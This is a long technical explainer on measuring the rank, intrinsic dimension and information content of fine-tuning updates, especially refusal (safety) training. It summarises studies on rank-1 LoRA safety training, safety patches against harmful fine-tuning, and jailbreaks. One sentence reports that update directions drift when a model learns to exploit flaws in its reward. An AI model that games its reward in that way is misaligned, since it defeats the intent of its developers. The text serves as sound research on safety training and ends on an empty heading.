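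Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates, with stable ranks of 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2. On SmolLM2 a single direction held 21% of the energy, although a model can learn little from this text beyond word frequencies. Altaf checked whether the update mainly pushed the model towards common words, but the instruction and code updates did this too, so the result remains unexplained. Even so, it shows that a low stable rank can't be taken as a sign that the model has learned something simple and coherent.

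Altaf also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that people or a grader preferred. A control run used the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of them, leaving no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model from the real run chose the preferred reply 65% of the time and the model from the control run 51%, about chance. The stable ranks of their weight updates were 5.3% and 5.5%.

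None of these runs trained on refusals, so safety training could still affect the spectrum in a way that other training does not. Researchers would need a matched run on other data to show this.

### The same singular values in a broken model

Some studies measure the rank of the full weight matrix W before and after training, instead of the rank of ΔW. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Timber* that the entropy effective rank of W barely changes during post-training, which they took as evidence that post-training is superficial. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) also reports only minor changes in the effective rank of W in most of the models it examines.

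Altaf reproduced the finding on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank of W by 0.13%. Altaf then added random updates of the same size to the base model. These changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from about 60% to 5%. Some answers failed because they hit a length limit, but only 7–8% of the answers that finished were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged model.

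In one version of this test, the random update had the same singular values as the real one and differed only in its directions. Accuracy with the random update was 5.8%. All five rank measures depend only on singular values, so they are identical for the two updates, although the real one produces a working assistant and the random one ruins the model. The test covered only one model and one task, but a single case is enough to show that an update's singular values do not determine its effect.

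Wu and colleagues also used the effective rank of ΔW as a cutoff, keeping the directions above it and shrinking the rest. On Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff left 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged, and Altaf found that shrinking the rest had no measurable effect on GSM8K. Shrinking the whole update evenly by about a quarter raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%.

### Measured ranks after safety training and LoRA

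Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning on refusals produced weight updates with a stable rank of 40 to 100, which they call "quite high". That is high compared with the rank of 1 that sufficed with LoRA, but low compared with the stable rank of a random update. In their 14-billion-weight model, a random update would have a stable rank of about 1,280 for the square attention matrices, which are 5,120 wide, and nearly 2,000 for the larger feed-forward matrices.

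A stable rank of 40 to 100 is about 1–2% of the maximum rank for the square matrices. The instruction update to SmolLM2 averaged 2.5%, so the refusal update looks like an ordinary fine-tuning update. The models and training settings differ too much for a closer comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that full fine-tuning harms reasoning because it changes many unnecessary directions. In their experiments, LoRA largely preserved reasoning, which supports that explanation better than the stable rank does.

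LoRA updates also tend to be concentrated in fewer directions than their nominal rank suggests. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three language tasks, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to the full width of the layer. The update's stable rank rose much more slowly than the LoRA rank and stayed within a narrow range. Part of that gap would appear even with random matrices, since the product of two random 768-by-768 matrices has rank 768 but a stable rank of only about 114.

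The optimiser accounts for another part. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with LoRA at rank 128, using either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each step nearly equal. One LoRA step changes both thin matrices, so to first order

change in BA ≈ (change in B)A + B(change in A)

Each term has rank at most 128, so a single step can have rank up to 256. With both optimisers, the number of singular values above a small threshold was close to 256. But AdamW's steps had a much lower stable rank than Muon's, with the same data and the same nominal rank.

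### Why rank can exceed what the data require

An optimiser such as Adam can turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank step. Suppose the gradient for one matrix has rows (1, −1, −3), (3, 1, −1) and (5, 3, 1). Each row equals the one above it plus (2, 2, 2), so the rank is 2. Early in training, Adam keeps little more than the signs of the entries, which form a rank-3 matrix with rows (1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1).

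The effect grows with the size of the matrix. In a 4096-by-4096 matrix, the same staircase pattern turns a gradient of rank 2 into a step of rank 4,096. This step has a threshold count of 100 and a stable rank of about 2.5. So the exact rank can increase greatly without any new information from the data, while the stable rank hardly changes.

Rank also builds up over many steps, as the gradients change direction. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) followed matrices that started at zero and found that their rank was still rising under AdamW at the end of training. Muon can produce a full-rank matrix in a single step. A longer run or a different optimiser can therefore raise the measured rank without any change to the dataset.

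The rank can also be much lower than the number of constraints. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, analyse a single example that requires Wx = y, with W starting at zero. If y has 4,096 entries, this imposes 4,096 independent equations on W, but a rank-1 matrix satisfies all of them. With shrinking step sizes, a sign-based optimiser that stands in for Adam ends at the first of these solutions, and Muon at the second:

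W = y sign(x)ᵀ/(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

W = y xᵀ/(x₁² + x₂² + …)

Both have rank 1, although they can give different outputs on new inputs.

The rank of a weight update describes the change that one optimiser made in one run. It sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of directions that the data constrain. If a low-rank update works, as rank-1 LoRA does for refusals, then the task needs no more than that rank, but a high rank after full fine-tuning does not show that the task needs a high rank.

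### Rounding errors

Many models are released with weights in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00002, an Adam step moves a weight by roughly 0.00002, which is less than half the gap, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. When Altaf ran the experiments in bf16, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf then repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, and almost every weight changed.

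Rounding can also add rank. The difference between two rounded checkpoints includes the rounding errors of both, which together resemble a small random matrix with many weak directions. In OLMo 2's preference-training stage, 39% of the update's entries were exactly zero. The threshold count was still 91% of the maximum, but only 13% of the update's singular values were larger than those simulated rounding errors could produce. This noise has little effect on stable rank because tiny singular values add little to the energy.

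Software that reports a "numerical rank" can have the same problem. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) explains that the default cutoff in the PyTorch library depends on the size of the matrix and the precision of the numbers. For a 4096-wide matrix in 32-bit precision, the default is about 1/2,000 of the largest singular value. The paper uses a cutoff ten times higher to keep rounding errors out of the count.

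Rounding mattered little for most of the thirteen pairs of released models that Altaf studied, but their updates were usually large. A short run on a few hundred refusals may change the weights much less, so rounding would affect its measured rank more.

### What the strongest directions carry

The strongest directions of a weight update can still contain useful information about what a model has learned. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. For updates from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to problems it attempts itself, this rank-1 version matched the fully trained model on a maths test. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*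 (2026) found that the top four directions accounted for most of the improvement in robot models, even where low-precision training had added high-rank noise.

The result was very different after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written replies, as safety fine-tuning usually does. Cai and colleagues found that the rank-1 version reached only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 62% after DPO. The 2.5% figure may make the top direction look less useful than it is. That direction held 7.7% of the size of the update, so scaling it up made it about 13 times stronger than in the trained model, which could damage the model by itself.

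That explanation does not fit another of their results. When they kept the strongest 90% of the directions in the supervised update, which needs very little rescaling, the model reached only 47% of full accuracy, which suggests that the weakest 10% mattered a great deal. But when Altaf removed the weakest 17% of directions from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update, accuracy on 300 maths problems did not measurably change. The two studies used different models and training data, and it is unclear which result is more typical.

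Knowing which directions are strongest is more informative than knowing how many there are. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the top singular vectors of an update correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning, but this does not show that any of them are specific to safety. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the dominant directions drift more during training when a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward than when it learns the intended task.

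Altaf compared whole updates by their cosine similarity, which is 0 if two updates are perpendicular. On Qwen, the instruction update had a similarity below 0.01 with both the Wikipedia and code updates, although the updates had nearly equal stable ranks. Two instruction runs with different seeds and mostly different examples produced updates with a similarity of 0.19. The kind of data therefore influenced the direction of the update, but even the two instruction updates were about 79 degrees apart.

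## The fewest adjustable numbers that suffice

To estimate how many independent changes a task needs, researchers let the weights move in only a few directions and add directions until training succeeds. The smallest number that works is the task's intrinsic dimension, which for language models is often a few hundred or a few thousand. A small intrinsic dimension mainly means that the task has many good solutions, and those solutions can behave differently outside the training data. It does not show that the data determine only that many directions.

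### Training in a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the standard method. For a model with D weights, they set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, z is a list of d adjustable numbers, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. P never changes, and z starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. Each training step computes the usual gradient, multiplies it by Pᵀ to find how the loss depends on z, and adjusts z. Every weight can still change, but only in the d combinations that the columns of P define. The experimenter repeats the run with larger values of d until the model performs well enough.

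The method relies on a fact about dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given plane but almost always misses a given line, because the two dimensions must add up to at least three. Similarly, if the good solutions form a flat set of dimension s in a D-dimensional weight space, a random d-dimensional slice almost always meets that set when d + s is at least D. The smallest d that works is therefore D − s, which is the number of independent directions that the task fixes.

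Li and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group had to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten equations leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and training in random slices first succeeded at d = 10.

The linearised model works the same way. Substituting Δθ = Pz into J Δθ = y − f₀ gives (JP)z = y − f₀, which has d unknowns. For a random P, these equations have a solution once d reaches the number of independent rows of J. So if the model must fit its targets exactly, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of independent constraints from the data.

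Real solution sets are curved, so the equality can fail. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice meets the solution set with probability one. They proved that it equals D − s for flat sets but can be higher for curved ones. In three-dimensional space, a plane has intrinsic dimension 1 because a random line meets it with probability one. The surface of a sphere is also two-dimensional, but its intrinsic dimension is 3 because a random line or plane can miss it. Under this strict definition, any bounded solution set has intrinsic dimension D.

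Experiments usually give much smaller numbers because they accept approximate solutions. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* finds that the chance of reaching a given training loss jumps from near 0 to near 1 as d passes a threshold. A lower target loss raises the threshold, and a lower starting loss reduces it. The intrinsic dimension therefore also depends on the starting model. A model that refuses most harmful requests before safety fine-tuning should need a smaller d than one that refuses none, even with the same dataset.

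### Early estimates

Li and colleagues trained a network with 199,210 weights to recognise handwritten digits. With only d = 750 adjustable numbers, it reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Across 20 networks trained on the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by only a third, so almost every extra weight added a degree of freedom without adding a constraint on the solution.

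They then gave the digits random labels, so a network could only memorise them. Memorising 50,000 labels to 90% accuracy took 190,000 adjustable numbers, or 3.8 per label. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how regular the examples are as well as how many there are. It can also be far below the number of constraints. With ten outputs per image, 50,000 images could impose up to 500,000 equations. A network trained within a 750-dimensional slice can't satisfy them all, but it can still classify most images correctly.

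*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. One task, with about 3,700 training pairs, was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, needed 1,861 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned accuracy. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with better pretraining, needed 322, or 207 when the method also scaled each layer separately.

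Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, but BERT-large needed 2,493 on this task, more than BERT-base, until the researchers added the layer scaling. They also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of later tasks kept falling as pretraining went on.

These figures are upper bounds, because a better-chosen slice may need fewer directions than a random one. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base in full and saved the weights after each pass through the data. They then found the main directions in which the weights had moved, and trained a fresh copy using only 32 of these directions per layer, together with the usual input and output layers. Its average score on eight tasks was 81.2, compared with 82.1 for full fine-tuning and 72.5 for random slices of the same size.

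But the 32 directions came from a run that had already solved the task, so they contained information about the solution that the count leaves out. In the extreme case, an experimenter could use the finished update as the only direction and adjust only its multiplier, which would reproduce the fully trained model exactly when set to 1. Any task would then have an intrinsic dimension of 1, so the measure means little unless the directions are chosen independently of the solution.

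### Thirteen numbers for mathematics

The most extreme result so far comes from mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to train fewer numbers than LoRA allows, since even a rank-1 LoRA update grows with the width of the matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, splits each weight matrix W into its singular directions and keeps the two strongest. U holds their output patterns, Σ their singular values and V their input patterns. The update is

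ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

where each Pᵢ is a fixed random two-by-two matrix and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. The update remixes the two patterns that the matrix already handles most strongly. Matrices can share the same vᵢ, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model started at 76% accuracy. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, and supervised training on written solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. The researchers attribute the gap to the many more bits that supervised training has to absorb, most of them irrelevant to the task. Safety fine-tuning usually trains on written replies, so the supervised results are the closer comparison.

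The gain also depended on the setup. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different training framework, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and adjusting 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect the format of the test rather than better arithmetic. Averaged over six maths tests, adjusting 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting 196 gave 87%.

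The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the training elicited behaviour the model could already produce. This explanation fits their findings that larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The researchers tested only mathematics, so their results don't show how many adjustable numbers refusal training would need.

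### Rank-1 safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran the closest equivalent study for safety. They used three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, that had become less safe while learning step-by-step reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The safety training data paired harmful requests with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA in the feed-forward blocks.

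To measure safety, they gave the models 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had another model judge the replies. They also tested the models on competition maths, graduate-level science and programming. All three models became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning and kept more of their reasoning ability. There were small losses in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-weight model on programming.

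They then varied the setup on the 14-billion-weight model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each version reached over ten passes through the data. Rank 1 gave the best combination on competition maths and was close to the best on science. Adding LoRA to the attention matrices made little difference.

Each feed-forward block has three matrices. The up-projection widens the activation, the gate controls how much of each widened entry passes through, and the down-projection narrows the result again. Changing only the up-projections worked about as well as changing all three, and better on programming. Changing only the gates or only the down-projections worked less well.

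The middle layers mattered most. The model with rank-1 changes to the up-projections in layers 17 to 32 of 48 did as well on maths and science as with changes in all layers, and slightly worse on programming. Changing the same number of early or late layers gave a worse trade-off. Each up-projection is 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-1 change to it has 18,944 adjustable numbers, and changes to all sixteen have about 303,000. Rank-1 changes to all three matrices in every layer have 2.7 million.

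### The cost of too much rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain LoRA's advantage with a linear regression model of two tasks. The base task stands for reasoning and the new task for safety, and the two depend on perpendicular sets of input features. The weights start at their ideal values for the base task. Inputs for the new task contain faint noise in the features that the base task uses, but the correct outputs don't depend on it. Full fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss by setting the weights on those features to zero, which removes the model's ability to do the base task.

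LoRA has to choose where to spend its rank. If the new task needs rank k and LoRA has rank r, the first k directions go to learning the new task. The remaining r − k delete the strongest directions of the base task. Up to a small error, the share of the base task lost in this way is at most

(r − k) / (stable rank of the base task's weights)

In the simulations, the base task had a stable rank between 1.2 and 118.5. One unit of surplus rank could therefore damage up to 83% of the base task at the lowest stable rank, but only 0.8% at the highest. LoRA should work best when the new task needs few directions and the base task is spread over many.

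The theorem assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling. In a short run, weights on features that contain only faint noise barely move, so full fine-tuning may do less damage than the theory predicts.

The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on language tasks. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, so the surplus rank did more harm. But they did not measure how many directions either ability uses. This model was also much smaller than the other three, and smaller models tend to need more adjustable numbers, so its size could also explain the result.

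### Repairing a fully fine-tuned model

Low-rank updates can also restore safety after someone has changed all of a model's weights. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. Some customers may upload harmful examples, so the company prepares a safety patch in advance and adds it to every customer's model after fine-tuning.

To train the patch, they alternated between two steps. First they fine-tuned all the weights of a copy of the model on a batch of harmful replies and a batch of ordinary tasks. Then they held those weights fixed and trained a LoRA patch to make the damaged model refuse harmful requests, always with the same sentence, and still do ordinary tasks. As the steps repeated, the patch had to work on an increasingly damaged model.

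After full fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B gave safe replies to between 2% and 18% of the StrongREJECT requests. The patch raised this to 100% in all six cases. When the customer data mixed harmful examples with ordinary tasks, the patched models gave safe replies to between 94% and 100% of the requests, and their accuracy on the ordinary tasks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

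*Safety at One Shot* restored refusals with a single example, but its method did less well in the comparison. It brought Llama back to 100% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but only to 13% after fine-tuning on a different set of 1,000. One example may be enough to undo mild damage but not more extensive damage.

The researchers chose rank 64 for the patch in every linear layer but did not show that this was the minimum. On the Llama model, the patch has about 168 million adjustable numbers, or 2% of the weights. A patch trained with the same settings on the undamaged model gave a safety rate of only 16%, and one trained only on the final damaged model gave 9%, no better than having no patch. All three patches were the same size, but only the one trained on a range of damaged models worked on new ones.

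### What a small number leaves undetermined

Random slices work because solutions are so common that almost any large enough slice contains one, so a low intrinsic dimension does not mean that only a few particular directions matter. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and needed only 1,861 adjustable numbers, which leaves about 110 million dimensions of freedom. A different random matrix P would give a different slice, and probably another solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues found that the choice of random P made little difference to accuracy on the digit task.

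Two such solutions can be nearly orthogonal. An update inside a random slice can have only about √(d/D) of its length along any direction fixed in advance, which is 0.4% for BERT-base. To move one unit along the minimum-norm update, the weights must therefore move about 240 units in total, nearly all of them in other directions. In the linearised model, that extra movement lies in the null space, so it can change outputs only on inputs outside the fine-tuning dataset.

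In the refusal score with three weights, the two English examples require w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so two adjustable numbers are enough. Suppose one draw of the random matrix P lets the weights move from (0, 0, −1) along (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0). The only solution they can reach is (1, 0, 1), which refuses everything in the other language. If the first direction is (1, 0, −2) instead, the only solution is (1, 0, −3), which readily complies there. Both solutions fit the data, so which model training produces depends on the draw of P.

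Safety training on real models also has more than one solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman took a rank-4 update and removed the parts that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of each original weight matrix. This lowered safety, but scaling up what remained made up for the loss. The altered update gave a similar or slightly better trade-off on three of four reasoning tests, so the exact directions that training had found were not necessary.

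Even rank-1 LoRA has far more adjustable numbers than a small safety dataset can determine. When applied to every matrix of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it has 2.6 million, which Morris and colleagues round to 3 million.

A model can also meet the usual 90% threshold without learning the whole task. Li and colleagues chose this threshold in their digit experiments because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and sometimes came close to D. But 90% of the final score can be much less than 90% of the improvement. In the experiments by Zhang, Liu and Shao, BERT-base scored 69.7% on the sentence-pair task with its main layers frozen and 84.5% after full fine-tuning. Reaching 90% of the final score, or 76.0%, takes only 43% of the improvement. For safety, the rest of the improvement may matter most, since a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests still answers one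 in ten.

The result also depends on which inputs are used to test the model. The StrongREJECT requests were new to the models but openly harmful, like the training requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, reasoning that stopping them usually takes other defences, such as input filters. *TRACE* likewise left ambiguous requests and attacks tailored to its patch for later work. If a model also had to refuse disguised harmful requests and answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, fewer weight settings would pass the test, so fine-tuning would need at least as many adjustable numbers. None of these experiments measured how many more, if any.

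## How much information a small dataset supplies

Two training runs can adjust the same number of weights but take very different amounts of information from their data, because one may set each weight roughly and the other precisely. Measuring that information in bits captures the difference and also helps distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model something new from fine-tuning that brings out what it could already do.

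### Code length

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a reply probability p, arithmetic coding can store the reply in about −log₂ p bits. A reply with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability one in a million takes about 20. This code length is the fine-tuning loss in different units. Training software usually reports the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

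The number of bits in a dataset depends on the model used to encode it. A refusal takes many bits to encode with a model that would have complied, but very few with a model that would have refused in the same words.

Data can determine the right position along a direction in weight space coarsely or finely. If that position could lie anywhere in an interval, halving the interval takes 1 bit of information, and narrowing it to a thousandth of its original length takes about 10 bits. In both cases, the data constrain one direction.

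The earlier example with curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 shows the same thing. In the Bayesian version of the linearised model, the data supply ½ log₂(1 + λ/α) bits about a direction with curvature λ, where α is the strength of the pull towards the starting weights. With α = 1, the four directions receive 3.3, 1.7, 0.5 and 0.01 bits, or 5.6 in total. A hundred times as much data of the same kind multiplies every curvature by 100, which raises the total to 15.5 bits but raises MacKay's effective number of parameters only from 2.4 to 3.5.

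### What an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits fit into a LoRA adapter, the set of thin matrices that LoRA trains. They used random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any compression must come from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter had stored the other 604. They trained on larger and larger sets until the total number of stored bits stopped growing.

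In a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter. These figures were still rising when training stopped, so the true capacity is probably higher. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) had already found, in *Physics of Language Models*, that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

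Pretraining helps a model learn tasks from few bits, but it did not increase this capacity. When training could also rescale the model's outputs, adapters on a randomly initialised model stored slightly more information than adapters on a pretrained one.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) predicts that LoRA will match full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity to store the information in the dataset. The total loss over the first pass through the dataset is a code length for its replies, so it is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise them. For language data, this limit is typically about 1 bit per token.

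Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on general instructions and on reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank runs kept pace at first, then slowed down at a point that depended on the rank. Which matrices were adapted also mattered. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices with about the same number of parameters. In the small model that Tan and colleagues studied, feed-forward adapters also held 1.5 times as many bits as attention adapters of nearly the same size.

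Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Each answer receives a single score, which supplies roughly 1 bit about what the reward favours, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model, with about 3 million parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning.

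That limit does not stop a model from memorising answers it already produces often. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy, but supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to those examples and reinforcement learning about 57. They also planted secret two-digit codes in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the codes, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one. Supervised training on refusals can likewise store wording that has nothing to do with safety.

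### The bits in 500 refusals

The 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter can hold about 6 million bits, at 2 bits each. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained for mathematics can hold at most 208 bits, since each is a 16-bit bf16 number.

A set of 500 short refusals falls between the two. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that Gemma-2-2B, before any safety training, had an average loss of 1.38 nats per token on safe replies to harmful requests. That is 2 bits per token. If each refusal has 30 tokens, the set contains

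500 × 30 × 2 = 30,000 bits

or about 4 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter could hold this 200 times over, but 13 numbers could not hold even a hundredth of it.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that stock refusals are as hard to predict as the more varied replies Huang and colleagues used, and that the model predicts the five-hundredth refusal no better than the first. If all 500 replies were the same sentence, the model would soon learn it, and the later copies would add almost no information. A model that already refuses most of the requests would also need fewer bits.

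Most of the 30,000 bits specify how to phrase a refusal rather than when to refuse. Suppose the developers add 500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. If the model initially gives refusing and answering equal probability, the choice between them supplies 1 bit per example, and less as the model learns to distinguish the two kinds of request. All 1,000 examples therefore supply at most about 1,000 bits about which requests to refuse. If the dataset contained only refusals, the model could learn to refuse everything, and the choice would soon supply no further information.

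### Elicitation and teaching

Code length counts everything in the replies, including details that are no use on new examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a measure that leaves those details out:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

The first term is the code length of the n training examples under a model that learns from them as it encodes them. The second is the code length of n new examples from the same source under the finished model. The difference is the information that the model learned from the data and can use again. If the labels are random, the expected difference is zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new examples.

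Ordinary training logs contain both terms. The first is the training loss added up over the first pass through the data, and the second comes from a held-out test set. Suppose a model trains on 500 refusals in batches of 100. The table shows two invented runs in which the loss on new refusals ends at 10 bits per reply.

| Refusals seen | Quick run: loss before last batch | Quick run: EDL per example | Slow run: loss before last batch | Slow run: EDL per example |
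|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | 28 | 58 | 9 |
| 300 | 12 | 21 | 50 | 26 |
| 400 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 32 |

After 500 refusals, the quick run has a code length of 100 × (60 + 20 + 12 + 10 + 10) = 11,200 bits. Encoding 500 new refusals would take 500 × 10 = 5,000 bits, so the EDL is 6,200 bits, or about 12 bits per example.

Donoway and colleagues associate the quick pattern with elicitation, in which training brings out a behaviour the model could already produce. The first examples have most of the effect, so EDL per example falls from the start. In teaching, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model must be trained on many parts of a task before any of them help with new cases. Teaching also takes more information in total.

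Elicitation and teaching also differ in how much adapter capacity they need. LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at 1 bit or more for teaching. In the quick run, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters would absorb only 0.002 bits per parameter. In a causal experiment, Donoway and colleagues also found that training a model on a skill beforehand turned a later teaching task into elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100.

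*Bits That Count* (2026) finds that if a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often elicit much of its best performance. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), found a similar result by counting trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

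One example can supply a lot of information when there is a list of candidate behaviours. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible, and only one of them calls for refusing a certain request. A refusal then has probability 1/1,024, so it supplies 10 bits and rules out the other 1,023 rules. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that one yes-or-no label can supply many bits, but that holds only when the label is surprising. A helpful answer would have been far more likely and would have ruled out just one rule. Averaged over both outcomes, a yes-or-no label cannot supply more than 1 bit.

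EDL has limits as a measure of safety training. It depends on the optimiser and learning rate as well as the data, and it was developed only for supervised training. Learning a fixed format can also make EDL per example fall early on, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. If the dataset uses stock refusals, the fall may show only that the model has learned the stock phrase. And because the test examples resemble the training examples, EDL does not measure how the model responds to other kinds of request.

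### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 examples and obtained a strong general assistant. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. This idea became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning than the hypothesis suggests.

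*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in bits. It defines task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program has access to the model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, an adapter or a prompt. The minimum length cannot be computed, but any program that works gives an upper limit. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for models with 3 to 32 billion weights to perform strongly.

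They also found that models fresh from pretraining could perform well on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. After large-scale post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. A small dataset can therefore do more with a post-trained model, partly because earlier, much larger datasets have already supplied most of the information the model needs.

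The evidence on safety is mixed too. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only the last matrix of Llama 2, which turns the final activation into token scores. They trained it to imitate the outputs of Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta had already aligned. In the 7-billion-weight version, the base model gave harmful replies to 66% of a set of harmful questions, and the changed model gave none. The change only partly reproduced the chat model's reasoning, raising accuracy on grade-school maths from 4% to 14%, compared with the chat model's 23%.

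That change was shallow in that it altered only the last matrix, but that matrix has about 131 million weights, and the chat model's outputs supplied far more information than a few hundred refusals would. A stronger sign that the base model could already refuse is that, in the same study, a prompt containing a few worked examples cut harmful replies from 66% to 7% without changing any weights.

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same base model on the *LIMA* data raised its rate of harmful replies from 66% to 84%. The base model could refuse, but training on general helpful answers made it more helpful rather than more likely to refuse.

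### Repair with a single example

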